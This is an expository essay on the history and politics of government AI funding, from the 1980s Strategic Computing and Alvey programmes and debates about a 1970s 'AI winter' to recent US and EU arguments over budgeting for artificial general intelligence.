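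According to the same article, Cooper told the House Armed Services Committee that the new computers might have 10,000 times the capability of existing ones, and that the balance of military power could depend on "superintelligent computers". Ron Newman, who circulated the article on a computer network, asked whom Cooper had in mind, since everyone knew how backward Soviet computing was. It was a good question, because Cooper's case drew on rivalries with both Japan and the Soviet Union, and neither country posed the whole threat he described. Japan competed with the United States in computers but was a military ally, while the Soviet Union was a military rival that could not compete in computers.

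Rivalry with the Soviet Union also makes it harder to say how much competition with Japan contributed to the funding. Reagan was increasing defence spending faster than any previous president had in peacetime. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, had told Cooper that the president planned to double the defence budget in five years. DARPA might well have received more money for computing even if MITI had announced nothing, though perhaps not $600 million over five years for machine intelligence.

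### The Defense Science Board task force

Cooper and DeLauer also wanted an outside body to confirm that the military could use the technology. In January 1983 DeLauer set up a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on science. DARPA funded the task force. Its chairman was the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate who had worked on DENDRAL with Feigenbaum. Ron Ohlander, the DARPA official who would reassure AI researchers at the 1984 meeting in Austin, served as secretary. The board's minutes record that DARPA had requested the study, but that any recommendations should stand on their own merit.

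DeLauer asked the group which military uses deserved priority. He did not ask it to review the underlying technology or the competition with Japan. The group reported in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the first funding. The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) said DARPA was "absolutely right" to drive the research with three specific problems, and recommended four further uses, including logistics and the simulation of warfare.

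They were more cautious about feasibility. A laboratory demonstration might use 100 rules and take a day to answer, they noted, but a life-or-death situation in combat would need 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. Better hardware could increase the speed but could not supply the rules, which somebody had to get from human experts one at a time. The members warned that collecting the rules might cost more than everything else combined. At their July 1983 meeting they had put the practical limit at about 1,500 rules, less than a quarter of what DARPA wanted for the land vehicle.

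The task force could not agree on when the applications would arrive, and Lederberg wrote that members held "authentically diverse expectations about the pace of success". The report prints their conflicting opinions in signed appendices. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the software for IBM's System/360 computers, thought that DARPA emphasised "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable" and feared that it would waste a generation of bright young scientists on problems not yet ready to be solved. He preferred to develop powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving. Robert Everett, the president of the MITRE Corporation, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers.

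ALPAC showed in 1966 that a divided field and a doubtful forecast could be enough to stop new projects. In 1984 two eminent engineers expressed similar doubts in an official report, with no visible effect on the budget. This was partly because Congress had already started the programme, which means it committed itself before the Pentagon's own advisers had agreed on whether the applications would work in time.

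### Britain's Alvey programme

The Fifth Generation also led to more spending outside the Pentagon. American electronics firms formed a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, in 1983, and the European Community started its own programme, ESPRIT, in 1984. Britain is the most interesting case because its government had been so discouraged about AI.

In October 1981, a British delegation attended the Tokyo conference where Japan presented its plan. The British government then asked John Alvey of British Telecom to lead a committee on how the country should respond. This led to the Alvey programme, which began in 1983 and was worth about £350 million over five years. The government provided about £200 million and industry the rest. The programme covered chips, software engineering, how people interact with computers, and "intelligent knowledge-based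 systems". The last of these was largely AI under another name, without the associations AI had carried since 1973.

Nobody had refuted Lighthill in the intervening ten years. The combinatorial explosion was still unsolved, and no one had built a general-purpose program. Yet his report, which had discouraged the research council from funding AI for most of a decade, lost its influence within about two years of an announcement in Tokyo. On the rivalry view, this shows how little judgements of feasibility matter once a competitor appears.

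However, the British government could fund expert systems without rejecting Lighthill's argument, because they were the kind of narrow, knowledge-rich program he had praised in 1972. The timing is harder to explain, since a government persuaded by the technology alone could have acted years earlier.

### Expert systems and what the money bought

A defender of feasibility judgements can reply that expert systems had improved greatly by 1981 and that officials noticed. DARPA called them perhaps the "most stunning" of the recent advances and gave a military reason for wanting them. In a recent conflict, a radar had tracked enemy aircraft until the pilots began to approach in groups of four and then split up in different directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group and lost all four. The solution was simple, but writing and testing it at home and then flying it to the radar sites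 took several days. An expert system keeps its rules separate from the rest of the program, so DARPA hoped that people could change them quickly when the enemy changed tactics.

This was a sensible argument, and it did not depend on Japan. Kahn had also begun to restore IPTO's budget before the Fifth Generation project existed. He had made budget growth a condition of taking the job in 1979, and by 1982 the budget had recovered to $82 million. Japan's announcement came too late to explain most of that recovery. And the Japanese probably would not have started their project, nor would the Americans have feared it, if nobody had thought such machines were feasible.

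Rivalry also does little to explain how DARPA spent the money. Congress had approved the programme partly for fear of losing AI to Japan, but most of the first year's funding went to chips, networks and computers. According to Roland and Shiman, microelectronics received 29.8 per cent, infrastructure 23.4 per cent and new computer designs 19.1 per cent. The three applications that Cooper had used to sell the programme received 14.7 per cent. AI received 13 per cent, or about $6.4 million, and only one of the year's 39 research contracts was for expert systems. Applications were due to receive a larger share later, and AI needed more planning before it could use much money.

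That was close to what Kahn had wanted in 1982. He believed that chips and computers had to improve before AI could, and projects in those areas were ready to start. The Japanese concentrated on logic programming, and the British spread their effort over four fields. Fear of falling behind helps explain why all three governments found money within about two years of one another, but what each one funded depended on what its own specialists thought would work.

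## The view that AI did not collapse in the 1970s

The historian Thomas Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that AI grew steadily throughout the 1970s. He says people who call 1974 to 1980 the "first AI winter" have mistaken the troubles of a few laboratories for those of the whole field. Writers who blame broken promises, the Lighthill report or defence policy usually assume, contrary to Haigh, that AI as a whole declined in the mid-1970s.

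Haigh argues that people kept joining the field despite its setbacks. He accepts that the founders had wildly overestimated their methods. He also accepts that many of the central problems in planning, game playing and learning turned out to be "NP-complete" or worse, which means that nobody knows a method sure to solve large cases in a reasonable time. DARPA was also attaching more conditions to its money.

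### Members, students and books

Haigh's best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, when Lighthill's report came out, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, when the AI winter should have been at its worst, it had 3,500. Its membership grew by about 19 per cent a year before 1973 and 23 per cent a year afterwards, while the ACM as a whole grew by less than 5 per cent a year between 1969 and 1978. One ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART by 1978, and these figures imply that fewer than one in 40 did in 1969.

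However, computer science was booming as a university subject, and AI may simply have grown with it. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, as Haigh notes in another column in Communications of the ACM. The number grew by about 20 per cent a year, almost the same as SIGART's average growth between 1969 and 1978. So AI may have kept its share of new computer scientists without increasing it, which would still be far from a collapse.

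Haigh also used Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts how often phrases occur in a large collection of English texts. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s, while use of the related terms "cybernetics" and "automata" declined sharply. Growth in the use of "artificial intelligence" had stalled only in the mid-1960s, which most accounts call a golden age for AI. These counts are weaker evidence than the membership figures, because people who wrote books attacking AI used the phrase too.

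Nearly 1,000 people registered for AI's main international conference in 1977. Haigh compares this with the ten pioneers at Dartmouth in 1956. The figure shows that the field had become large, but Haigh gives no attendance for other conferences in the 1970s, so it doesn't show whether the field grew after 1973.

Teaching also expanded. The ACM's first model curriculum, in 1968, had one AI course out of 22, meant for master's students and a few undergraduates. Its planners called the course "essentially descriptive" and suggested teaching it as a survey of examples. The 1978 version recommended an elective on specific topics, such as search and the representation of knowledge, and put LISP, a programming language popular in AI, into a core course. Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. In 1979 AI researchers founded their own national association, partly because SIGART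 needed the ACM's approval for its budgets and publications.

None of this proves that the new members worked full-time on AI. The SIGART Bulletin later described American AI as a few highly visible sites, many smaller groups, and a "diffuse set" of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Joining a society also costs much less than running a laboratory. Membership could keep rising for some years after a funding cut, as students who had started before the cut finished their degrees, but it is hard to see how this delay could make the group grow faster for five years.

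### Why insiders remembered a collapse

If the field was growing, the widespread memory of a disaster needs explaining. Haigh argues that the large DARPA contracts "awarded on a handshake" went to only a few institutions, and that people from those institutions were the most likely to give keynote speeches, write memoirs and shape how people in the field remembered its past.

Six of the nine invited papers at the 1977 conference came from a small group made up of Simon, Minsky, McCarthy, two of Simon's former students, and a student of one of those students. DARPA's funding was almost as concentrated. The National Research Council describes a two-tier system, with Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute at the top and nine other universities, including Rutgers and Texas, below them.

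Historians then repeated the insiders' emphasis. Haigh points out that the best-known histories by AI researchers, including Nils Nilsson's, are organised around shifts in government funding. But he thinks online summaries, such as Wikipedia's, did more than scholarly histories to establish the idea of a 1970s winter. The archived Wikipedia article *AI winter* names 1974–80 as one of two "major winters". It lists the Lighthill cuts and DARPA's frustration with speech research among several "smaller episodes", although they are the main evidence for the 1974–80 winter.

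Haigh has since softened the wording slightly. TWiT, a podcast network, summarises him as saying that the elite laboratories went through a funding "frost" while most working researchers did not face a crisis. This is easier to defend than the claim that nothing happened. On this view, Heilmeier's demands or Lighthill's opinions may still explain why a given laboratory lost money, but there was no failure of the entire field to explain.

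### What the budgets show

Membership figures are not evidence of funding levels, and the figures for public spending on AI in the 1970s are poor. The National Research Council gives yearly totals for federal AI spending only for 1984 to 1988. The available figures for the 1970s cover all of DARPA, all of its computing office IPTO, or AI over a long period without a yearly breakdown.

| What the figures cover | Amounts | Adjusted for inflation? |
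|---|---|---|
| All of IPTO | $9 million in 1962, $23 million in 1970 | Not stated |
| All of IPTO | Level from 1975 to 1977, $82 million in 1982 | Not stated |
| All of DARPA | Fell steadily from 1970 to 1976, still below the 1970 level in 1979 | Yes |
| DARPA's basic research on AI | More than $50 million in total, over more than ten years to 1975 | No |

The figures for 1962 and 1970 come from Norberg and O'Neill's 1996 history of IPTO, which the National Research Council cites. Roland and Shiman give the figures for 1975 to 1982 and the trend for DARPA as a whole. The trend comes from 1981 congressional testimony by DARPA's director, Robert Fossum, who was trying to rebuild the agency's budget and so had a reason to stress how much it had lost. The last row is Licklider's estimate from his April 1975 message to the laboratories.

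IPTO's total spending is a poor measure of its spending on AI. Licklider's $50 million averages no more than about $5 million a year, roughly a fifth of what IPTO spent in 1970. In 1972 much of the office's money went to the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and to ILLIAC IV, an experimental supercomputer. AI funding could have fallen or risen by half without changing the total much. Even Licklider's narrower figure depends on what counts as AI, because DARPA ran its programmes on speech and on interpreting images separately from the one it called "Intelligent Systems", which included AI.

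Inflation makes a large difference in this decade. To express a later budget in 1970 dollars, one multiplies it by the price level in 1970 and divides by the price level in the later year. The American consumer price index averaged 38.8 in 1970 and 96.5 in 1982, so IPTO's $82 million becomes

82 × 38.8 ÷ 96.5 = $33 million

The budget had apparently more than tripled since 1970, but its purchasing power, measured by consumer prices, had risen by only about 43 per cent, assuming neither budget figure was already adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices are only a rough guide to the cost of research, because salaries made up much of that cost and computers were getting cheaper.

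The same index rose from 53.8 in 1975 to 60.6 in 1977, so a "level" budget under Heilmeier, if it stayed the same in dollars, lost about 11 per cent of its purchasing power. Basic research lost more because its share of IPTO's money fell from about 60 per cent at the start of the 1970s to about 40 per cent in the second half of the decade, according to Roland and Shiman. If that whole fall had happened between 1975 and 1977, basic research would have lost about 41 per cent of its purchasing power.

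That figure is probably too high, because the change began earlier. The National Research Council says that applied work already took more than half of IPTO's budget in the early 1970s, which contradicts Roland and Shiman's starting point. Their account of the recovery is also unclear, because they report some improvement in 1978 and 1979 but also call 1979 a low from which the budget then climbed. The size and dates of the change are therefore less clear than its direction.

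How much the leading laboratories lost is also uncertain. The National Research Council says that Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford lost little, but it is describing the changes that began under Roberts in 1969, and it gives no yearly amounts. Its account therefore can't disprove Moravec's story that DARPA later cut contracts to almost nothing. The losses are clearest at the Stanford Research Institute, which had committed heavily to robotics before DARPA moved money out of the subject.

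### How a field can grow while its laboratories shrink

Suppose a government spent $10 million on AI in 1973 and the same amount in 1978. Prices rose by about 47 per cent between those years, so the second sum would buy only what $6.8 million had bought in 1973. If the field grew as fast as SIGART's membership, the money available per member, in 1973 dollars, would fall from about $8,060 to $1,950. Researchers who depended on these grants could reasonably call this a collapse, even though the growing number of researchers would be a good reason to deny it.

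Most of the new members had to find other support, but more was available than before. Roland and Shiman report that the federal share of funding for the country's computer-related research fell from half in 1965 to a quarter in 1975 and 15 per cent in 1979, largely because the computer industry was growing. That industry spent little on AI before the 1980s, so the growth of university teaching probably mattered more to AI researchers.

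Peter Hart's career shows that a researcher could lose a grant and stay in AI. Hart worked on the robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. When DARPA's money for it ran out, he turned to expert systems and became known for PROSPECTOR, a program for geologists, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM. He went on to run an AI laboratory for the oil services company Schlumberger and in 1983 co-founded an expert systems company. Counting cancelled projects would treat his move as a loss to AI, even though the number of AI researchers stayed the same.

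This kind of movement also helps explain why the Pentagon could return to AI so readily. Its advisers evidently had not given up on the subject. In the summer of 1981, before Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, the Defense Science Board ranked AI second among technologies, according to War on the Rocks.

### Which measure would count as a winter

An AI winter is usually defined as a period of reduced funding and interest. Much of the disagreement about the 1970s comes from ambiguity over whether both must fall. If a fall in either is enough, almost any decade contains a winter somewhere, because some funder is nearly always making cuts. But if both must fall, there was no general winter in the 1970s even if grants shrank, because rising membership in AI organizations shows that interest was growing.

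A sensible test for a history of government funding would count a period as an AI winter in a country if public spending on AI across all agencies, adjusted for inflation, stayed well below its earlier level for at least three years, and the number of people working on AI also fell. The first condition excludes the cancellation of a single programme, and the second excludes a period when a growing field changes sponsors. Three years is arbitrary, but long enough to exclude an ordinary budget delay.

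| Measure | What happened between 1974 and 1980 | Decline? |
|---|---|---|
| SIGART membership | Nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978 | No |
| "Artificial intelligence" in print | Became more common | No |
| IPTO's budget | Level from 1975 to 1977, so down about 11 per cent after inflation | Yes, modest |
| IPTO's basic research | A smaller share of a budget that was losing value | Yes, probably large |
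| DARPA's speech and robotics research | Speech programme ended, money moved out of robotics | Yes, severe |
| All American public spending on AI | No yearly total | Unknown |
| British public funding for AI | Basic research lost much of its support after 1973 | Yes |

The United States fails this test for a winter because the number of people working in AI rose. It might also fail on funding, since the National Science Foundation took over some of the basic research that DARPA gave up, and nobody has published a combined total. Part of the decline at DARPA came from general pressure on defence science, which also affected fields such as mathematics that had not promised thinking machines. The National Research Council found that the Pentagon's funding for mathematics and computer science reached a two-decade low in 1975.

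Britain came closer to a collapse. The SRC paid for most university science, so when it lost confidence in AI, researchers had few other places to apply for money. Haigh's figures are of little help because he does not separate SIGART's British members from the rest. The departments at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex survived, but they could have done so while short of money for years. "Winter" is a reasonable description of British AI funding, but without a count of researchers there is no proof that the field itself shrank.

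### The decline that Haigh accepts

In Communications of the ACM, Haigh calls the AI winter that began in the late 1980s the real one and says that it lasted two decades. DARPA was turning away from AI by then, but he relies at least as much on evidence from outside government. At its peak in the late 1980s, the phrase "expert system" was as common in print as "artificial intelligence", and the use of both then fell steeply. By 2010 writers used "artificial intelligence" less than a third as often as they had at the peak.

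The market for expert systems failed as well. Companies had bought the software to replace scarce experts, but had to hire new experts to maintain it. The computer maker DEC, whose system for configuring orders was the most famous success, had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems in 1989. Few other companies could afford that. This decline affected many people whom DARPA had never paid, whereas in the 1970s AI had hardly any commercial market.

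One of Haigh's measures, the Turing Award, is unconvincing. He notes that no AI researcher won the award, the highest honour in computer science, between 1995 and 2010. But none won it between 1976 and 1993 either, a period that includes the late 1970s, when he says AI was growing, and the boom of the 1980s. As he observes himself, major awards come years after the research.

Some measures of AI activity also rose during the winter that Haigh accepts. American patents related to AI increased from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, according to the National Research Council, though some of the increase came from changes in the rules on patenting algorithms. In 1991 the ACM and another professional society included AI and robotics among ten subjects that every computer science student should study, though for only nine lecture hours. Haigh acknowledges that teaching and research held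 up better than the decline in discussion of AI suggests, and that in South Korea both publications and funding rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

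## The view that budgets should prepare for human-level AI soon

Since 2024, some American advisers, legislators and defence analysts have argued that AGI may arrive within years, and that government budgets should allow for it before anyone can be sure. The president of the European Commission has also cited a forecast of this kind when discussing the EU's budget.

ALPAC in 1966 and Heilmeier in 1975 wanted evidence of useful results before they would support more spending. People who hold the newer view think a government that waits for such evidence will get it too late to act on it.

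### The cost of being late

Part of the case is that the first country to build human-level AI could gain a large and lasting advantage. Jacob Helberg, a member of a congressional commission on China, told Reuters in 2024 that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. But most technologies spread, so supporters of this argument need to explain why a lead in AI would last.

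In a March 2026 letter to the defence secretary, Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, raised a possible reason to prepare (reproduced in Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). AI systems that became good enough at AI research could help to build better systems, which would then do the research better still. Banks asked whether this could give one side an "enduring" lead. He left the question open, and the answer depends partly on how easily a rival could copy or steal the leader's work.

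Governments are also slow to buy things. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that new computing infrastructure had meant a wait of three to five years. If human-level AI is four years away, a government that waits for clear signs before it starts building may finish after it arrives. To shorten the wait, Stanley said, the Pentagon planned to build its own large computing centres on federal land and use companies' existing computers in the meantime. Long procurement times are therefore a better argument for starting early on power stations and secure buildings than on anything the government can rent.

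None of this requires a confident forecast of when AGI will arrive. Jim Mitre, who helped the Pentagon set up the office that Stanley now runs, wrote a paper in 2025 with the engineer Joel Predd on the security problems that AGI would create. They did not try to guess whether it would arrive in a few years, a few decades or never. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), an interview about the paper, Mitre said it was "plausible" that AGI would arrive soon, and prudent to think it through because the consequences would be so great. Banks wrote that nobody knew whether progress would be fast or slow, and that the Pentagon should prepare for both.

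### A worked example

This is the reasoning behind insurance, and simple arithmetic shows how it works. Suppose that a government can spend $20 billion now on secure computing centres, specialist staff and defences against hostile AI, and that the work takes four years. If human-level AI arrives in five years, these preparations will save the country $200 billion in losses. If it doesn't arrive by then, the money is wasted. If C is the cost, L the loss avoided and p the probability that human-level AI arrives in five years, then

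Expected net benefit = p × L − C

| Probability of arrival | Expected loss avoided | Expected net benefit of preparing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $10 billion | −$10 billion |
| 10 per cent | $20 billion | 0 |
| 20 per cent | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| 40 per cent | $80 billion | $60 billion |

The government should pay if the probability is higher than C ÷ L, which is 10 per cent here. A minister who puts the chance at 20 per cent should therefore spend the money, even though she thinks human-level AI probably won't arrive soon enough for the preparations to be useful. A critic who shows only that the forecast is probably wrong hasn't defeated the argument.

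The result depends heavily on how long the preparations take. If they take one year instead of four, and clear signs appear two years before human-level AI does, the government can wait for the signs and spend the $20 billion only if it needs to. With a 20 per cent chance of arrival, waiting reduces the expected cost to $4 billion and raises the expected net benefit from $20 billion to $36 billion. Waiting is the better policy unless the preparations would take longer than the warning allows.

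The example also assumes that preparing does no harm. If the spending alarmed a rival and made a $300 billion crisis 10 percentage points more likely, it would add $30 billion to the expected cost, turning the net benefit of $20 billion into a loss of $10 billion. A programme to build AGI first is much more likely to have this effect than one that trains staff and studies the risks.

A more basic weakness is that nobody knows how large L is. Someone who puts it at $10 trillion needs only a 0.2 per cent chance that human-level AI will arrive to justify the $20 billion. An official in 1960 could have used the same figures to justify the same spending by giving Herbert Simon's forecast for 1980 a one in 500 chance of being right. Defenders can fairly reply that human-level AI deserves a much higher probability now. According to Stanley, 1.2 million people were using the Pentagon's platform for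 advanced commercial AI models by May 2026, and nothing comparable existed in Simon's day. But this reply depends on evidence about p, and large enough stakes had seemed to make that evidence unnecessary.

### The commission's "Manhattan Project-like" programme

The boldest official version of this view appears in the *2024 Report to Congress* of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. The commission's 12 members unanimously approved the report, which was published on 19 November 2024 with 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress should create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win a race to AGI. The original Manhattan Project produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

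The commission defined AGI as systems that at least match human abilities in every area of thought and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different standards, since a machine that only equalled people in every area would meet the first but not the second. This matters for a budget because officials would need to know which machine they were paying for and when they could stop.

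The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch two powers.

- **Multiyear contracts.** The executive could make long commitments to leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, with funding to match. Congress usually provides money a year at a time, so a company that builds a data centre for the government risks losing its customer before the building has paid for itself.
- **A "DX" rating.** This is the highest priority in the system that the Pentagon uses to have its orders filled before other customers'. The defence secretary would give it to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

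A critic writing in the newsletter Hyperdimensional explained that the rating could put the government first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sold, for space in existing data centres, and for ordinary equipment such as electrical transformers, though it would not let the government seize private property. The critic thought the programme could conceivably cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The commission proposed no budget, and Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that it had given no specific investment strategies.

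### How good the evidence of a Chinese race was

Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the commission did not say this in its published findings. Its chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), says that China was investing heavily in AI for its economy and armed forces, and was making rapid advances with "mixed success". The United States led in AI models and total computing power, and with its allies it had an advantage in advanced chips. Each country had some advantages in data. The chapter gives good reasons to think that China wanted to lead the world in AI, which is different from running a crash programme to build human-level AI.

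As far as the critic in Hyperdimensional could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere in the roughly 800-page report outside the recommendation. He suspected that some commissioners had added the recommendation to test the public's reaction. He also questioned whether AGI was like a bomb. If it was more like electricity or the computer, which armies use for almost everything, a secret project to build one decisive weapon would be a poor model. He doubted that the United States would win a race run by governments, because China might be able to build huge data centres faster.

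The recommendation also left out practical matters that would determine the cost. The critic asked who would run the project, whether the leading companies would have to merge, who would choose between their technical approaches, and whether their many foreign employees could take part. The sponsors of Strategic Computing had also used a foreign threat to sell it, but its 1983 plan was far more detailed.

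The commission may have had evidence it couldn't publish. Its members received classified briefings, and it puts some of what they learn in a classified annex. Because outsiders can't check this, they have reason to keep an open mind about China's intentions but not to accept the claim.

Supporters of the programme can also argue that American officials are poor judges of what China is doing. Banks wrote that the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community in 2025. The surprise is a good reason to improve intelligence on Chinese AI, which is what Banks mainly asked for. It doesn't show that China's government had decided to race for AGI, since a company can build an excellent model without such a decision.

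Their best reply is that the United States should prepare even if China is not racing, because the expected harm from being late could still be high. This is a good argument for preparation in general but a weaker one for the commission's programme. If nobody else is racing, the leading country has time to be careful, and a crash programme could waste that time. Mitre said such a project made perfect sense for someone concerned only with keeping the American lead, but it might spur China to race and make the world less stable. He saw a similar flaw in calls for a moratorium, which could reduce the risk of losing control of AI but let another country get ahead. He thought a sensible strategy had to consider all the security problems at once.

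The commission's emphasis has since changed. Its ten leading recommendations of November 2025 included no public call for an AGI programme, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, though one recommendation, on advanced technologies including AI, was classified. *Two Loops*, a research paper the commission published in March 2026, repeats the definition of AGI but concentrates on how China uses freely available models in its factories, where they generate data for further improvement. On this account, China could gain an important advantage without reaching AGI first. In November 2026 the commission reported that China remained significantly behind in available computing power, mainly because of American export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

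### Section 1535 and the order for a forecast

Congress has taken up a much cheaper idea, an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, introduced a bill to require one on 31 July 2025. The bill had one co-sponsor, a Democrat, according to AIP's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial* (2025). House and Senate negotiators put a revised version into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that authorises defence programmes, and it became law as section 1535 on 18 December 2025.

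The table compares the text of the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) with the final law, as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Systems that could match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks" | None |
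| Resources to consider | Those needed to adopt AGI, including through purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Broad needs for money, staff and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |
| Report to Congress | 31 January 2027 | 31 January 2027 |

The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence. Stanley's post also comes with a seat, as does that of the comptroller, who manages the Pentagon's budget. These people could change what the Pentagon buys if they agreed that human-level AI was close. But they are very busy and may leave the work to subordinates.

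The committee must write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach or achieve AGI. It must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead there, "across multiple time horizons". The law lists several, including today's leading models, AI agents, new kinds of chip, and neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain. The committee must similarly assess America's adversaries, including any attempt they make to build AGI, and plan defences against their use of it. It must also consider how commanders would oversee and override such systems.

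Congress has therefore ordered a forecast, but the law doesn't require a date or a probability. The committee could comply by describing several possible futures without saying how likely each one is. That would be of little use in a calculation that depends on p, like the one above. The law also doesn't define AGI, so two members who agreed completely about the technology could still give different dates. A machine that equalled people at most cognitive tasks would count as AGI under Rounds's bill but not under the commission's stricter wording, and it might arrive years before a machine that met the commission's definition.

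The section provides no money. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the committee has no dedicated staff or budget and must draw on what the Pentagon already has. Elsewhere in the same act, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, Congress authorised $150 million a year for two years to run new controls on American investment in sensitive technologies abroad. The committee could still affect later budgets, because its strategy must include resource requirements and "measurable goals" to support the department's budget decisions. But its report is not due until January 2027, eighteen months after Rounds introduced his bill, and Congress would then have to act on it.

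### What the committee has done

The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, and it is not publicly known whether it did. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed or had met, and no announcement had appeared by early December. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, since the law doesn't require it to tell anyone when the committee starts work. Even if the committee started on time, it may have only three or four meetings before its report is due.

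There are some hints that the committee has not been a priority. In his letter of 3 March, Banks asked for a staff briefing on it within 60 days, which the Pentagon could have given in private. On 14 May Stanley sent the House subcommittee a long written statement on the Pentagon's plans for AI. It covers targeting systems, drones and computing centres, but does not mention the committee or AGI.

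The Pentagon's leaders do accept a version of the argument that being late is dangerous. Their AI strategy, issued in January under the Pentagon's new secondary name (Department of War, 2026), describes the military use of AI as "a race". As Kraus notes, it also says that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend. But the strategy mainly aims to get existing commercial models to soldiers quickly, and officials can spend a great deal on that without any opinion about when human-level AI will arrive.

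In October 2026 President Trump announced a separate body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to keep the United States in the lead, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. One of its leaders, Emil Michael, also has a seat on the section 1535 committee as the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The new force may take over part of the committee's role, or may only reduce the time its members have for the committee.

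Some legislators want the Pentagon to go further. In June 2026 Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, offered an amendment to the next year's defence bill, published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It called for an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" with specialist staff, crisis exercises and yearly progress reports. Under the amendment, the Pentagon would define several tiers of AGI by what systems can do, such as carry out cyberattacks or improve other AI systems, and use these tiers when planning purchases and gathering intelligence. That would fill the largest gap in section 1535. The Pentagon would also assess the value of running its own secure, centralised project to develop AGI. The commission had wanted Congress to fund such a project without further study.

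## The view that budgets should not rest on such forecasts

Critics of this reasoning think predicted dates for human-level AI should not influence budgets, however carefully officials hedge them. They can accept that human-level AI is possible, and even that it may be close, but they distrust the evidence behind the dates. Many of the most confident forecasters run companies that need investors and customers, and officials have no good way to test their forecasts before committing money. Officials who believe the forecasts may buy what the forecasters sell and neglect less glamorous research. If a predicted date passes without human-level AI, their successors may turn against the whole field, as some sponsors of machine translation did in the 1960s.

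In the best-documented recent case, the president of the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), gave a date for human-level AI in a speech about the budget. The Commission later had to explain where the date came from.

### A date in a budget speech

The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and the present plan ends in 2027. On 20 May 2025, two months before the Commission proposed the next plan, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the annual EU budget conference that when governments negotiated the present budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

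She concluded that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, so the EU had to be able to move money as circumstances changed. She did not ask for money to build human-level AI or to prepare for it. In the present budget, 90 per cent of the money had been committed in advance and less than 4 per cent was flexible. That is less than €51 billion over seven years, out of about €1,270 billion at 2025 prices. Her next example was storms, floods and heatwaves, whose timing nobody could predict either.

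Her argument does not depend on the new date being right. The Commission's expectation had moved by 24 years during one budget, which is a good reason not to fix seven years of spending based on any such expectation. Proof that both dates were guesses would strengthen the case for flexibility. But the date also made the speech sound urgent, and it put the Commission's authority behind a claim that AI companies were making about their own products.

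The claim was also vague. A machine could "approach" human reasoning in mathematics and still be unable to do most office jobs, so the forecast was weaker than one of human-level AI. Von der Leyen gave no way to tell whether it had come true.

### Where the date came from

Von der Leyen had used almost the same words three months earlier, at an international summit in Paris. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (von der Leyen, 2025), she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. In May she said "we expect", presenting as the Commission's own an opinion she had earlier attributed to unnamed others.

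The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission under the EU's rules on access to documents what the statement was based on. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The Commission cited the professional knowledge of its own departments and a review of the scientific literature, and it named four people. Three were chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose companies develop leading AI models, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips used to run such models. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and a Turing Award winner.

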